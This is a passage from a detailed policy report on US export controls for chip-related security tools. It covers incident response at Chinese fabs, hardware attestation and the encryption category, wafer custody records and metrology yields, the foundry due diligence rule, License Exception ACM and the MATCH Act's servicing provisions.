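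An exporter that does not know what the factory makes may not need a licence under § 744.23, because the section then covers only items in the list's electronics category, which does not normally include the response kit. But the responders will be reading the factory's files and may soon find out what it makes. The next tool they send may then need a licence that the previous one did not.

Section 744.6 of the EAR (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*) largely prevents the US firm from avoiding the problem by using a foreign-made kit that is not subject to the EAR. A US person, which includes a company, needs a licence to ship such an item to an advanced fab of a Chinese-headquartered company if it knows that the item will be used to develop or produce chips. It also needs a licence to service foreign-made items already in use for that purpose. Removing malicious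 code from a Japanese machine on the production line could count as servicing it, even if the responder brings no kit.

Section 744.6 exempts individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or listed partner countries, unless a Chinese company is the employer's majority owner. According to BIS, the exemption protects the employee but not a US employer. An American engineer at a Japanese security firm could do the work without a licence under this provision, but an American firm would need one to send the same engineer. The section also exempts activities not directly related to supplying or servicing items for advanced chip production, which should cover a clean-up confined to the accounts department.

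The firm can still publish its analysis. Neither § 744.23 nor the US-person rule for advanced fabs would then apply to the analysis, but the intruder could read it too. The firm can also run a test from a server in the United States, which BIS does not count as an export of the testing software. Sending the factory unpublished technical results may still count as an export, and removing what the test finds may count as servicing.

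If the exemption doesn't apply, the firm has to apply for a licence. BIS usually presumes denial, but it may review the application case by case because foreign firms sell plenty of similar security software. If a Korean company owns the advanced fab in China, BIS presumes approval. Neither presumption shortens the wait, which averages 62 days, a long time to leave an intruder in a network.

If a private Chinese factory makes only older chips and is not on the Entity List, the US firm can usually send it the whole package without a licence.

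### A Chinese factory with state ownership

Many Chinese chip companies have some state money in them, so the exporter must decide whether the factory is a government recipient. If it is, the exporter cannot use ACE for the launcher, even during the break-in.

ACE does contain an ownership test for government recipients, but it applies only to utilities (including telecoms and internet providers), transport businesses, and retail or wholesale firms that deal in goods on Wassenaar's munitions list. Such a company counts as partly government-owned or operated if a government holds at least 25% of its voting shares or can appoint most of its board. A 40% state holding therefore does not by itself make a chip factory a government recipient.

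The factory could still count as a government recipient, because the list of such recipients is expressly incomplete. The general definition covers any entity that "provides any governmental function or service", and anyone acting on its behalf. A factory that sells phone chips commercially would probably fall outside this definition, even if the state owned a large share of it, but one that runs a research programme for a ministry might be covered. If the factory makes military chips, the exporter would also have to check whether it is a "wholesale" firm, since that category includes companies that manufacture munitions-list goods.

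Suppose the factory makes older chips, is not on the Entity List and counts as a government recipient. The US firm can still send the malware samples, the search program and the analysis, because none of them depends on ACE. Only the launcher needs a licence. Without the launcher, the factory can learn how the intruder got in and remove the malicious code, but it will have to find another way to test the repair. If the factory did not count as a government recipient, the firm could send the launcher without a licence too.

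If the factory makes advanced chips, its ownership hardly affects the result, because § 744.23 applies to both private and state-owned fabs. If the factory has links to military intelligence, a stricter part of § 744.6 would also apply, which forbids US persons from performing without a licence any service they know may benefit a military-intelligence user in China.

### How ACE has worked in practice

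The figures BIS published with the rules are forecasts, not records of use. BIS found 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing list entries that the rule affected. It assumed that all 120 of these that went to D:1 or D:5 countries would need a licence, though some might have qualified for ACE as incident response or as exports to favoured recipients.

The new entries had no shipment history, so BIS started from total US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services, worth $55.7 billion in 2019. It assumed that 12.1% of these exports needed a licence, the same share as for exports generally, and that the average shipment was worth $40,000, giving about 168,000 shipments. It then estimated that 0.6% of them, or 1,010, could use ACE and that 0.03%, or 50, would need a licence, without explaining either percentage. The starting figure is an odd choice, since BIS states in its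 own guidance that the EAR control goods, software and technology rather than services.

One commenter said the resulting estimate of $2,520 a year in compliance costs was far too low. BIS answered that nobody had supplied a better figure. Actual use of ACE will be hard to count, because exporters file nothing with BIS when they use it and much of what they send is downloaded.

The corrections of May 2022 are firmer evidence of how difficult the exception was to write. Besides correcting the clause on police and digital artifacts, BIS had to rearrange the restrictions because their double negatives confused readers. It also closed a loophole. An exporter who knew that a customer would misuse a launcher could not use ACE, but could add encryption to the launcher and use the encryption exception, which had no such restriction. BIS added the restriction to that exception for code-breaking and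 network-penetration tools.

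## Attestation, encryption and the chips that carried a security label

One of ACE's limits did not apply to the encrypted launcher because a security feature had put it under another part of the control list. AI chips can be reclassified in the same way. Current chips contain hardware that encrypts data, and many can also produce attestation reports for an auditor abroad. US export law treats these two functions differently. It controls encryption that keeps information secret, but mostly does not control cryptography that only proves where information came from.

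### How attestation works

Attestation lets an auditor in Washington check whether a server in Malaysia contains a genuine Nvidia H100 with unaltered firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip. The auditor receives a signature that only the chip can make, whereas a dishonest operator could fake photographs and serial numbers.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of how the H100 does this, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and Nvidia's software. In outline, attestation has five steps:

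1. Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip during manufacture. The key is unique and permanent, and only a small security processor inside the chip can read it. A second key, derived from identities built into the silicon, signs the reports. A chain of certificates lets outsiders confirm that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature and computes a hash of the code. A hash is a short number calculated from a whole file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.
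3. The auditor's verifier program sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the random number and the hashes into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the random number, and compares the hashes with the values it expects for approved firmware.

The verifier sends the chip a random number n, and the chip returns a hash m with a signature s on the pair (n, m). The verifier accepts the report only if s matches the chip's public key, n is the number it just sent, and m is on its list of expected values. The check on s detects counterfeit chips, the check on n detects old reports that an operator has replayed, and the check on m detects altered firmware.

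The AI chip's report covers only part of the machine, because a program starts on an ordinary processor, which passes work to the AI chip. Confidential computing protects both. The customer's program runs in an encrypted virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the server that the data centre's staff cannot read. The H100 needs a host processor with matching protection from AMD or Intel, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the combined check on Nvidia's newer chips, in which the Intel processor reports on the software in the virtual machine and the AI chip reports on itself. The AI chip releases its encryption keys only after the attestation succeeds.

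### What a valid report proves

Together, the two reports show that a genuine chip loaded known firmware and that the server loaded a known program at launch. They do not show what the program is for. A company could use the same program to train a translation model and a missile-guidance model, and the hash would be the same because the difference is in the data, which the program reads after launch.

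To learn more, the auditor would need a program that records its own work, and would have to read the program's code before accepting its hash. CNAS expects that hardware could one day report how much computing a training run used, or what type of data, without revealing the code or the data. Measuring the amount of computing is easier, since the program does not have to identify what it is processing.

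Attestation does not show where a chip is, which takes a separate location check. It also cannot guarantee that reports arrive. Confidential computing does not protect availability, as Gu and colleagues point out, so whoever controls the server can block the reports. An operator can also leave confidential mode off. A missing report might mean smuggling, a power cut or routine maintenance, so the auditor needs a rule on how long a chip may go without reporting.

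These features were designed for cloud customers who distrust the data centre's operator. In export control, the suspect may own the chip and can take it to a laboratory. Nvidia's security design is meant to protect against an operator who taps the link between the processors or tampers with the firmware, but not against an attacker who opens the chip's package and probes the circuits inside. CNAS warns that commercial designs need much more hardening against well-resourced attackers with physical access.

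Opening a chip's package carries a high risk of destroying the chip. That gives some protection against a smuggler who wants to copy the chip's key so that a computer in Malaysia can impersonate the chip after it has gone to China. Each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to risk every chip in the shipment. A flaw in the firmware or the host processor is more worrying because it may affect every machine of that type at once. Researchers have already found several such flaws in AMD's and Intel's systems.

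Both sides also have to trust Nvidia, which keeps most of the relevant firmware secret. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two processors inside the H100 produces the attestation report, since a conference talk named one and Nvidia's patents name the other. They do not think the answer matters for security, because both processors sit inside the protected part of the chip. But neither a Chinese data centre that suspects a back door nor an American auditor can rule one out by reading the code.

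### What the encryption category covers

Encryption products have their own part of the Commerce Control List, Category 5, Part 2, where the main entries are 5A002 for hardware and 5D002 for software. Products in these entries normally need a licence for almost every country unless an exception applies. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, as of 12 August 2026, limits the central paragraph of 5A002 to "cryptography for data confidentiality" above certain key lengths, such as 56 bits for ordinary symmetric encryption. Nearly all modern encryption exceeds these lengths.

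The definition leaves out authentication, digital signatures and data integrity, as well as the key management that supports them. Attestation consists almost entirely of these functions. The hash shows that the code is intact, and the signature shows which chip produced the report. The list therefore already excludes these functions of a security chip, but still controls the encryption that keeps data secret. This distinction is sensible because signing data does not stop an intelligence service from reading it.

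Other exclusions apply to whole products, such as bank equipment and some smart cards. One that could help with custody records covers networked devices for civil industry that only protect sensor data the user cannot change. The list gives physical location as an example of such data. An electronic seal that encrypts reports of a crate's position might qualify if it uses published or commercial encryption standards and the user cannot easily change them.

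For products that remain in the category, the main relief is License Exception ENC, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. The exporter's duties depend on the product:

| Product | What the exporter must do | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption product | Classify it and send BIS a report | Any user outside Groups E:1 and E:2 |
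| Encryption chip or programming toolkit that is not mass-market | Ask BIS to classify it and wait 30 days | Any user outside Groups E:1 and E:2 |
| Sensitive product, such as a network-penetration tool | Ask BIS to classify it, wait 30 days and report sales | Outside a list of partner countries, mostly non-government users |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC* requires exporters of the sensitive products to report their sales twice a year. Users in the partner countries can generally receive a product as soon as the exporter files the classification request.

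Mass-market products get even easier treatment. These are, roughly, products that anyone can buy off the shelf and whose encryption the user cannot easily change. After classification, they move to 5A992 or 5D992, and the encryption and national security controls no longer apply. They remain subject mainly to an anti-terrorism control, which does not apply to China.

Under ENC, unlike ACE, BIS often learns about the product, and a reviewer at Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency, examines the requests and reports. The review covers the product rather than each buyer. Once BIS has classified a security chip, the exporter can sell it repeatedly and send patches without a new request, as long as the encryption does not change. If BIS raises no objection within 30 days of a complete request, the exporter may go ahead, although BIS can pause the 30-day period to ask for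 information. Licences take an average of 62 days each, so ENC is a light burden by comparison for a product with many customers. However, BIS learns little about who buys most of these products.

### A verifier, a security chip and an AI chip

A stand-alone verifier that only checks signatures and compares hashes performs excluded functions, so it should fall outside the main encryption entries. Real verifiers often do more, and one that fetches its reports over an encrypted connection may belong in 5D002, or in 5D992 if it is a mass-market product. The encryption entries also cover some software related to listed hardware, so a verifier made for a single restricted chip might need a ruling from BIS.

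Publishing the code could remove the problem, and Nvidia has published nvTrust, its attestation toolkit. But mass-market encryption software remains subject to the EAR until the exporter has completed the classification steps, even if it would otherwise count as publicly available.

The verifier's use also matters because Section 744.23 restricts items for supercomputers in China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with a commenter that the section does not cover an item that plays no part in developing, producing, operating, installing or maintaining a supercomputer or chip. A verifier on an auditor's laptop in Washington is clearly not covered, but one that a Chinese supercomputer needs before its chips will release their keys arguably helps to operate the machine.

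The exclusions should cover a small security chip on a server's circuit board that can only store a key and sign reports. If the chip can also encrypt files, it probably falls under 5A002 as a product whose primary function is information security. Unless it qualifies as mass-market, the exporter asks BIS to classify it and waits 30 days. ENC then allows sales to any user outside Groups E:1 and E:2, even a Chinese government agency, if the chip has none of the sensitive functions. End-use controls and the Entity List still apply.

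An AI chip with built-in encryption can also fit 5A002. The entry covers computers and their components as well as security products, if they encrypt data for confidentiality and no exclusion applies. An H100 in confidential mode encrypts the data it exchanges with the host processor, so it can meet the same description as the small security chip, even though it does far more computing.

### How BIS closed the encryption route

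Each product on the control list normally has one entry number, which largely determines the rules that apply to it. In October 2022 BIS created entry 3A090 for AI chips above a performance limit and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A fast chip with encryption could instead belong in 5A002, the encryption entry. If the limit had applied only to the two new entries, an exporter might have been able to send such a chip to China under License Exception ENC, or without any exception if it was a mass-market version.

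BIS had foreseen this, and its 2022 rule also required a licence for products "identified elsewhere" on the list that matched the performance of the new entries. On paper, the rule closed the route from the start, and BIS later attributed its changes to confusion among exporters rather than to cases of evasion. Still, the route was a real possibility. One commenter noted that many of the affected products had already been eligible for ENC.

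Companies could not tell from the entry number which security products were also restricted AI chips. Their shipping software relies on those numbers, and several commenters predicted mistakes. BIS agreed, and in October 2023 it replaced the general clause with new ".z" paragraphs in nine existing entries. Six of those entries concern security products. Five are in the encryption category, and the sixth is 4A005, the entry for the launchers that ACE covers.

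Paragraph 5A002.z.1, for example, covers a product that fits the central paragraph of 5A002 and also meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090 or 4A090. Paragraph 5A992.z does the same for mass-market products. Exporters can no longer rely on a product's security status alone and must also measure its performance.

The limits use BIS's measures of total processing performance and "performance density", which is roughly total processing performance divided by chip area. The lower tier in the 2023 rule began at a total of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a total of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. A security chip that stores keys falls far below these thresholds. An H100 has a total of about 16,000, assuming that the 12 million units in the November 2026 rule equal 750 H100s.

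BIS then had to revise other rules that treated the old entry numbers leniently. Shanghai Huahong Grace, a Chinese chipmaker, was on a list of preapproved recipients and could receive anything in 5A002 and 5A992. BIS limited the company's approval to the older paragraphs of those entries, so that it would not cover restricted AI chips with encryption. It made a similar change to the Russia sanctions, where an exclusion for mass-market encryption products would otherwise have covered 5A992.z. Exporters must now put the ".z" classification first in the goods description of their electronic export filing, and on the invoice for hardware. Officials can then tell an AI chip from an ordinary security product without inspecting the shipment.

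### The correction of April 2024

The new paragraphs also loosened some controls by mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had attached the AI chip control to them but removed several older controls, including those for national security. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2024) gives the example of a listed high-performance computer, which needed a licence or an exception for every country except Canada. With a restricted AI chip inside, the computer moved to a new ".z" paragraph and needed one only for the countries covered by the AI chip control. Germany was not among them, so adding the restricted chip made the computer easier to export there.

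BIS restored the older controls on 4 April 2024, about four and a half months after the 2023 rule took effect. BIS had also created licence exceptions for certain less powerful AI chips, and an exporter might have put such a chip into another controlled product just to qualify. To prevent this, BIS now requires encryption products that use those exceptions to meet the conditions of ENC as well.

In the same correction, BIS limited the harm to legitimate trade by generally keeping the earlier exceptions for these products outside China and the other restricted destinations. This makes the rules easy to misread, because ENC lists 5A002.z.1 among the products that exporters can classify themselves, but § 740.2 bars its use for chips going to China.

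By August 2026 the list had split the paragraphs by performance. Paragraph 5A002.z.1.a corresponds to the upper tier of AI chips and z.1.b to the lower, while 5A992.z.1 and z.2 divide mass-market products the same way. The printed text required a licence to export upper-tier 5A992.z products to any destination. By Legal 500's count, however, exporters of advanced chips needed licences for only about 40 countries before November 2026, so the printed list alone does not reliably show when a licence was needed in practice.

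The ".z" entries show that a drafter who exempts a security function must still test the performance of the whole product. A rule that exempts "chips with attestation" would exempt any AI chip with a signing key, no matter how fast it is. The performance test must also add to the existing controls rather than replace them, or a faster product may be exempt from rules that apply to a slower one.

Deciding what counts as the whole product is harder. In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to exempt computers that contain a single restricted chip. BIS refused, because exporters could then have shipped the chip inside a computer to avoid the controls. But it advised exporters to classify network security appliances and DNA sequencers without regard to the chips inside, since it does not treat these as general-purpose computers. If an appliance then falls under 5A002, the ".z" paragraph reapplies the performance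 test. If it falls under an entry with no such paragraph, an exporter might be able to ship a restricted chip abroad inside it for the buyer to remove.

### When the proof also hides the work

A security chip calls for care because of what it can hide as well as how it performs. In confidential mode, Blackwell chips encrypt the model's weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers in memory and on the links between chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves its memory and the direct links between chips unencrypted, and Nvidia added encryption for both in the next generation.

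This is valuable in a well-run foreign data centre, because an intruder who controls the servers still cannot simply copy the weights. It also prevents the operator from seeing what a customer is doing, so someone who has stolen a model could run it on rented confidential machines without the operator recognising it.

Under the November 2026 rule, encryption does not stop an operator from checking the limit on computing for Chinese-headquartered customers, because the operator can still see how many chips each customer rents. The exemption for recommender systems is harder to check because it depends on what the customer's program does. An operator who cannot look inside the virtual machine cannot tell whether the program is recommending products or training a language model.

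Attestation offers a partial solution. The customer could agree to run only a program that the operator or an inspector has read, and the server's report would include a hash showing that this program had loaded. The program would have to be too narrow to train a language model. If it accepted any code or model that the customer supplied later, the hash would reveal almost nothing.

In ordinary confidential computing, the customer decides which attestation measurements to accept and who sees them. An inspector who receives a valid report with an unfamiliar hash learns only that the server is running code the inspector doesn't recognise. To make the report useful, a licence or contract would have to give the inspector fresh reports on request, the list of approved hashes and access to the code behind them. CNAS argues that good designs could allow this without secret surveillance or theft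 of intellectual property, but someone both sides trust would still have to read the code.

The encryption category's distinction between proving and hiding would be a useful starting point for an exemption, since the exemption could then cover attestation without covering confidential mode. The distinction works well for a verifier program or a simple signing chip. Nvidia's AI chips combine both functions, so an exemption for them would need conditions on how the buyer uses the chip after delivery.

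## Measuring and tracking tools in chip factories

A signing chip can prove its identity without computing any faster, but measurement in a chip factory is harder to separate from capability because it is part of making the chips. Engineers inspect wafers repeatedly during production so that they can correct a fault before it spoils thousands more. The EAR's general definition of "production" includes inspection, testing and quality assurance. A simple exemption for measuring equipment would therefore exempt production equipment.

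Measurement in a fab covers three jobs: counting wafers and chips, identifying them with serial numbers and seals, and metrology, which measures their defects and dimensions. An auditor mostly needs counts and identities, and collecting these barely changes a fab's output. Engineers use metrology to find out what is going wrong, which can help them get twice as many working chips from the same wafers.

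### Custody records in a fab

Wafers arrive blank, usually with a serial number that the supplier has engraved near the edge. They travel between machines in closed carriers, and the fab's own software records each stop. An auditor wants to know whether these records balance. For a month that begins with an empty production line, the balance is:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + wafers still in production

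Suppose a fab started 1,000 wafers and can show 850 finished, 50 scrapped and 80 on the line. Twenty are missing. The fab could hide them by reporting only 980 starts, so the auditor should also look at the wafer supplier's sales records, which the fab does not control.

Chips are harder to trace once they are cut from the wafer, because the engraved number stays behind on the wafer's rim. Each chip can carry its own identifier, such as a number or a secret key stored in its circuits. Alternatively, the fab can count the chips into a sealed container and the packaging plant can count them again when it opens the container. If the seal is broken or the counts differ, something probably happened in transit.

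Fabs already track their wafers because they could not run otherwise. An audit log from abroad adds protection against later editing, which does not increase output. But a log that records which machine handled each wafer could help engineers find the cause of defects. If most of the faulty wafers went through the same etching machine, for example, they would know to check that machine. An established fab has this information anyway, but a new one might not. A log that records wafers only when they enter, leave or are scrapped does not give engineers this help, and its totals still balance.

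Counting wafers does not show how many working chips a fab has made. If a fab finishes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips each and declares a yield of 20%, it should have 12,000 working chips and 48,000 rejects. If the true yield is 44%, it has 26,400 working chips and can secretly divert 14,400 of them by declaring them scrap. To catch this, the auditor needs the pass-or-fail results of the final tests, and has to count the rejects and see the fab destroy them. The auditor does not need to know where on a chip a defect lies or what caused it, which is the information engineers want.

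### How inspection raises yield

An inspection machine typically scans a wafer after a production step and compares neighbouring chips, which should look identical. Engineers examine any differences, trace them to a machine or process, and fix the cause. Without inspection, they might not learn of a fault until the finished chips failed their tests, and the fab could have repeated it for weeks by then.

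A simple formula gives the effect on yield:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of fatal defects per chip. If defects land at random, exp(−A × D) is the share of chips with none.

Nvidia's H100 has an area of 8.14 square centimetres. If the density of fatal defects, D, is 0.2 per square centimetre, the average chip has 1.63 fatal defects and the yield is about 20%. If engineers cut D to 0.1, the average falls to 0.81 and the yield rises to about 44%. On a wafer with room for 60 such chips, the number of working chips rises from about 12 to about 27. The fab gets roughly 2.3 times as many working chips without buying another wafer or lithography machine.

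Smaller chips gain much less from the same improvement:

| Chip area | Yield at D = 0.2 | Yield at D = 0.1 | Increase in working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 82% | 90% | 1.1 times |
| 4 cm² | 45% | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 8.14 cm² | 20% | 44% | 2.3 times |

AI processors are among the largest chips, so an inspection machine is worth more to a fab making AI processors than to a fab making chips for washing machines.

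The formula holds only if defects are independent of each other and equally likely everywhere on the wafer, and if a single defect ruins a chip. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched. A common correction is Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the yield of the H100-sized chip rises from about 30% to about 51%, a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.3. Designers also include spare circuits, so some chips with a defect can still be sold. Some chips fail for reasons other than stray defects, such as a design mistake or a layer that is slightly too thick. The formula also doesn't show how much of the fall in D is due to the inspection machine and how much to the people who act on its results.

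Chinese fabs have a lot of room to improve their yields. They lack the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns in one pass, so they use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the critical layers two, three or four times. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes this method and cites yields as low as 20% for the 5-nanometre process of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. These are outsiders' estimates, and it is hard to judge a process by its yield without knowing the size of the chip. For a chip of a given size, the simple yield formula implies that a fab would have to remove about three-quarters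 of its fatal defects to raise its yield from 40% to 80%.

Repeated exposure also makes metrology more important, because each pattern must line up with the one before. Engineers use metrology tools to measure the misalignment and correct the machine. Controls on lithography machines limit how many wafers a fab can print, but better metrology raises the number of working chips on each wafer. Exempting metrology would therefore undo some of the effect of lithography controls.

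An auditor can usually determine how advanced a fab's chips are by having a laboratory abroad measure the features of a few finished chips. This way the fab never receives an inspection machine, though it may object that the examination exposes its customers' designs.

### How US rules treat metrology

The Commerce Control List names some metrology and inspection equipment. In December 2024, BIS restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment, including certain metrology and inspection tools, in the same package as the controls on high-bandwidth memory. An older entry, 3B002, covers some chip-testing equipment. Less capable inspection and testing equipment generally falls under 3B992, which does not by itself require a licence for China.

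Even so, the end-use control in § 744.23 requires a licence to send the less capable machines to advanced Chinese fabs. Because 3B992 is in the list's electronics category, the control also requires a licence when the exporter cannot tell whether a fab is advanced. If the fab makes only older chips and is not on the Entity List, the exporter can usually send these machines without a licence.

Export controls are less strict for final testing, which usually falls under the exclusion for assembly, testing and packaging in § 744.23. This helps auditors, who need the pass-or-fail results from final tests to count working chips. The exclusion doesn't cover machines that inspect half-finished wafers inside the fab, because their results can still change how the fab makes the next batch.

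Export controls work less well if allies sell similar machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the Netherlands restricted exports of measurement and inspection tools some time after the first US restrictions of 2022, and Chinese chipmakers bought many of them in the meantime. They may already own much of what a US exemption for measurement tools would let them buy, though they would still benefit from newer models, spare parts and software.

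### The foundry due diligence rule

A foundry, a fab that makes chips for other companies, can have perfect production records and still supply the wrong customer. Chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, reached the Chinese firm Huawei, which is on the Entity List. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites the case as an example of how Chinese firms use shell companies and intermediary chip designers to get around the controls. Counting wafers would not have exposed such an intermediary. The number of chips would have matched the order, and the serial numbers would have matched the invoice, because the false information was about who wanted the chips and what the chips could do.

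BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Foundries had relied on the designer's description of a chip's performance, which they had difficulty checking. The rule instead presumes that a logic chip, the kind that computes rather than stores data, is a restricted AI chip if a foundry makes it on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below. Rebutting that presumption requires someone BIS trusts to vouch for the chip.

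An attestation under the rule is a company's signed statement about a chip's performance, not a cryptographic report from the chip. It can come from an approved or authorised designer, an approved packaging firm or, if the foundry packages the chip itself, the foundry. Foundries must also fill in a vetting form for each design customer and report to BIS periodically. CSIS notes that a harmless chip may be stuck at the factory if no reliable party will sign for it.

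A foundry or packaging firm relies on a chip's transistor count when it vouches for the chip. The limit is about 30 to 40 billion transistors, depending on the year of export and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. Before the rule, the figure was 50 billion together with such memory. The firm estimates the count by multiplying the chip's area by the transistor density of the process. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, a chip would reach 30 billion transistors at about 305 square millimetres.

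This measurement is useful because the foundry knows the chip's area and process even if the designer lies about everything else. The count applies to the whole package, so a designer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large processor into smaller chips to be joined later. That is one reason the rule includes packaging firms. But the test is crude, because some processors for expensive laptops exceed the limit even though nobody would build a data centre from them. Their makers have to rely on the designer's status instead.

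The status of the designer is now the more important safeguard. Until 13 April 2026, designers based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States could be "authorized" without individual approval if they were not headquartered in China. Fewer designers have qualified since BIS revised that arrangement in November 2026. The CSIS analysis mentions reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders for packaging in Chinese plants, even approved ones.

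The rule gives foundries a commercial reason to keep the records an auditor would want, although it does not exempt any audit tool. A chip can be exported without a licence if it has a trustworthy history, but otherwise it may not be exported at all. The foundry still has to collect most of the information itself and check what designers and packaging firms tell it, and it is not a neutral auditor of its customers because they pay it.

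### License Exception ACM

A restricted chip may cross several borders between fabrication and use. A company might fabricate it in Taiwan, package it in Malaysia and store it in Singapore. BIS created a licence exception for these shipments. Its *§ 740.28 License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025) lets exporters send listed chips, software and technology to private companies for development, production or storage if the eventual customers are outside China.

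The ACM exception excludes final recipients whose headquarters or parent company is in China, so a Chinese company cannot receive the chips under it even at a plant in Malaysia. Firms controlled by a foreign government are also ineligible. Chips in the most tightly controlled tier qualify only if an approved or authorised designer created them, which links ACM to the foundry rule.

Exporters who use ACM must be able to account for the number of controlled items that enter and leave each facility, and must update these records at least every six months. This is similar to the wafer count, but covers finished or partly finished chips. If 10,000 processors arrive at a packaging plant and 9,300 leave in finished products, the records should show what happened to the other 700. However, because updates can be six months apart, a theft could go unnoticed for that long. The text also does not require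 tamper-evident records or an independent count of the rejects.

It has been unclear whether ACM is in force, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the entire rule that created it. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists ACM among the additions made by that rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that BIS published in January 2025. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, Jeffrey Kessler told BIS staff not to enforce the rule while the formal notice was pending. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, now labels the rule defunct.

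BIS's changes of November 2026 nevertheless left ACM in place, so it appears to be in force. It may also be more useful now that advanced chips need licences for Malaysia and Singapore, which both have large packaging and testing industries. A foundry in Taiwan should be able to use ACM to send an Nvidia processor to a privately owned Malaysian packaging plant if no end-use control applies.

Under ACM, BIS has already accepted counting chips as a substitute for an individual licence, but the exemption covers only the chips and not the tool used to count them. A tamper-evident log would rarely need a licence at the Malaysian plant anyway, but it would need one at an advanced fab in China, where ACM is unavailable.

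### When a security patch is also maintenance

A lithography machine contains many computers, and some machines in a fab run ordinary operating systems with ordinary security holes. In 2018 a variant of the WannaCry worm spread through TSMC's fabs after a mistake in installing software for a new tool, and it stopped production at several of them. A patch that prevents such an outage protects the fab, but it also serves the purpose of maintenance, which is to keep the machines running.

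How much a patch adds to output depends on what is in it. If it prevents one three-day shutdown a year, it saves less than 1% of the fab's annual production, far less than the gain from halving the defect density. But a supplier may bundle security fixes with improvements to the software that aligns the patterns, and better alignment could raise yield at an advanced fab. BIS already treats some of this software as a capability. The American Enterprise Institute notes that the December 2024 rule restricted software that could adapt DUV machines for the repeated exposures that advanced chips need.

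A supplier could release the security fix on its own and leave the alignment software unchanged. An auditor could check this by comparing hashes of the alignment software before and after the update. This would be extra work for the supplier, and some fixes couldn't be released separately because the security hole is in the alignment software itself.

Other maintenance has a much larger effect. The American Enterprise Institute reports that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often by engineers from the Dutch manufacturer ASML. Without this maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, claims that Huawei's machines could become obsolete within a few years if companies stopped both selling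 the best DUV machines and servicing existing ones. These forecasts depend on how quickly Chinese engineers learn to do the work themselves, which nobody can know in advance.

US companies already face restrictions on servicing advanced Chinese fabs, as in the case of incident response at a factory. A Dutch engineer who patches a Dutch machine is mostly subject to Dutch law, but American lawmakers want to change that.

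### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, one of three chip bills that Congress may add to the annual defence act, would press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment and its servicing. Its servicing provisions have softened over time. The March text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) called on allies to require licences for servicing at covered Chinese fabs "with a licensing policy of denial". The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), who sponsored the Senate version, described the bill as prohibiting the sale or servicing of the most essential tools in China and other countries of concern.

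The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April, calls for a licence requirement for servicing, but not that policy of denial. According to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill two days later.

The April text has no exemption for security work such as urgent fixes, incident response or audits. It defines servicing to include "updating software or firmware", in person or remotely, as well as testing, diagnosing, troubleshooting and training. A patch would count as an update, and finding out how malware got into a machine would probably count as diagnosing. Advice on protecting the machine could fall under "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance".

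The April text also covers servicing of lithography machines and any other item in a covered fab that is, or could be made, subject to the EAR. This includes foreign products that have any controlled American content or contain a chip presumed to derive from US technology, as most modern electronics do. If an auditor installed an electronic wafer counter at a covered fab, even recalibrating it could require a licence.

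The bill covers fabs in China that make advanced chips, all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment, and certain named Chinese chipmakers if US end-use or end-user controls already restrict them. It excludes advanced fabs that exist when it becomes law, as long as a company from outside the countries of concern continues to own and operate them. The bill would therefore not stop a Korean company's existing fab in China from receiving patches.

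The April text is unclear about how officials would decide on applications for servicing licences. It prescribes a presumption of denial for equipment exports but only "licensing requirements" for servicing. Under another part of the text, however, officials would certify each year that exports face a presumption of denial and that servicing applications are "reviewed under the same standard". If that means the same presumption, officials would usually refuse a licence for a security patch.

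The April text's minimum list of "key chokepoint" equipment also includes 3B002, the entry for chip-testing equipment. Exports of such equipment to most destinations in China would face a presumption of denial, even if the receiving fab made only older chips. The text evidently treats testing equipment as part of a fab's capability. Proposed AI treaties also have to either include or exclude testing equipment when they define chipmaking equipment.

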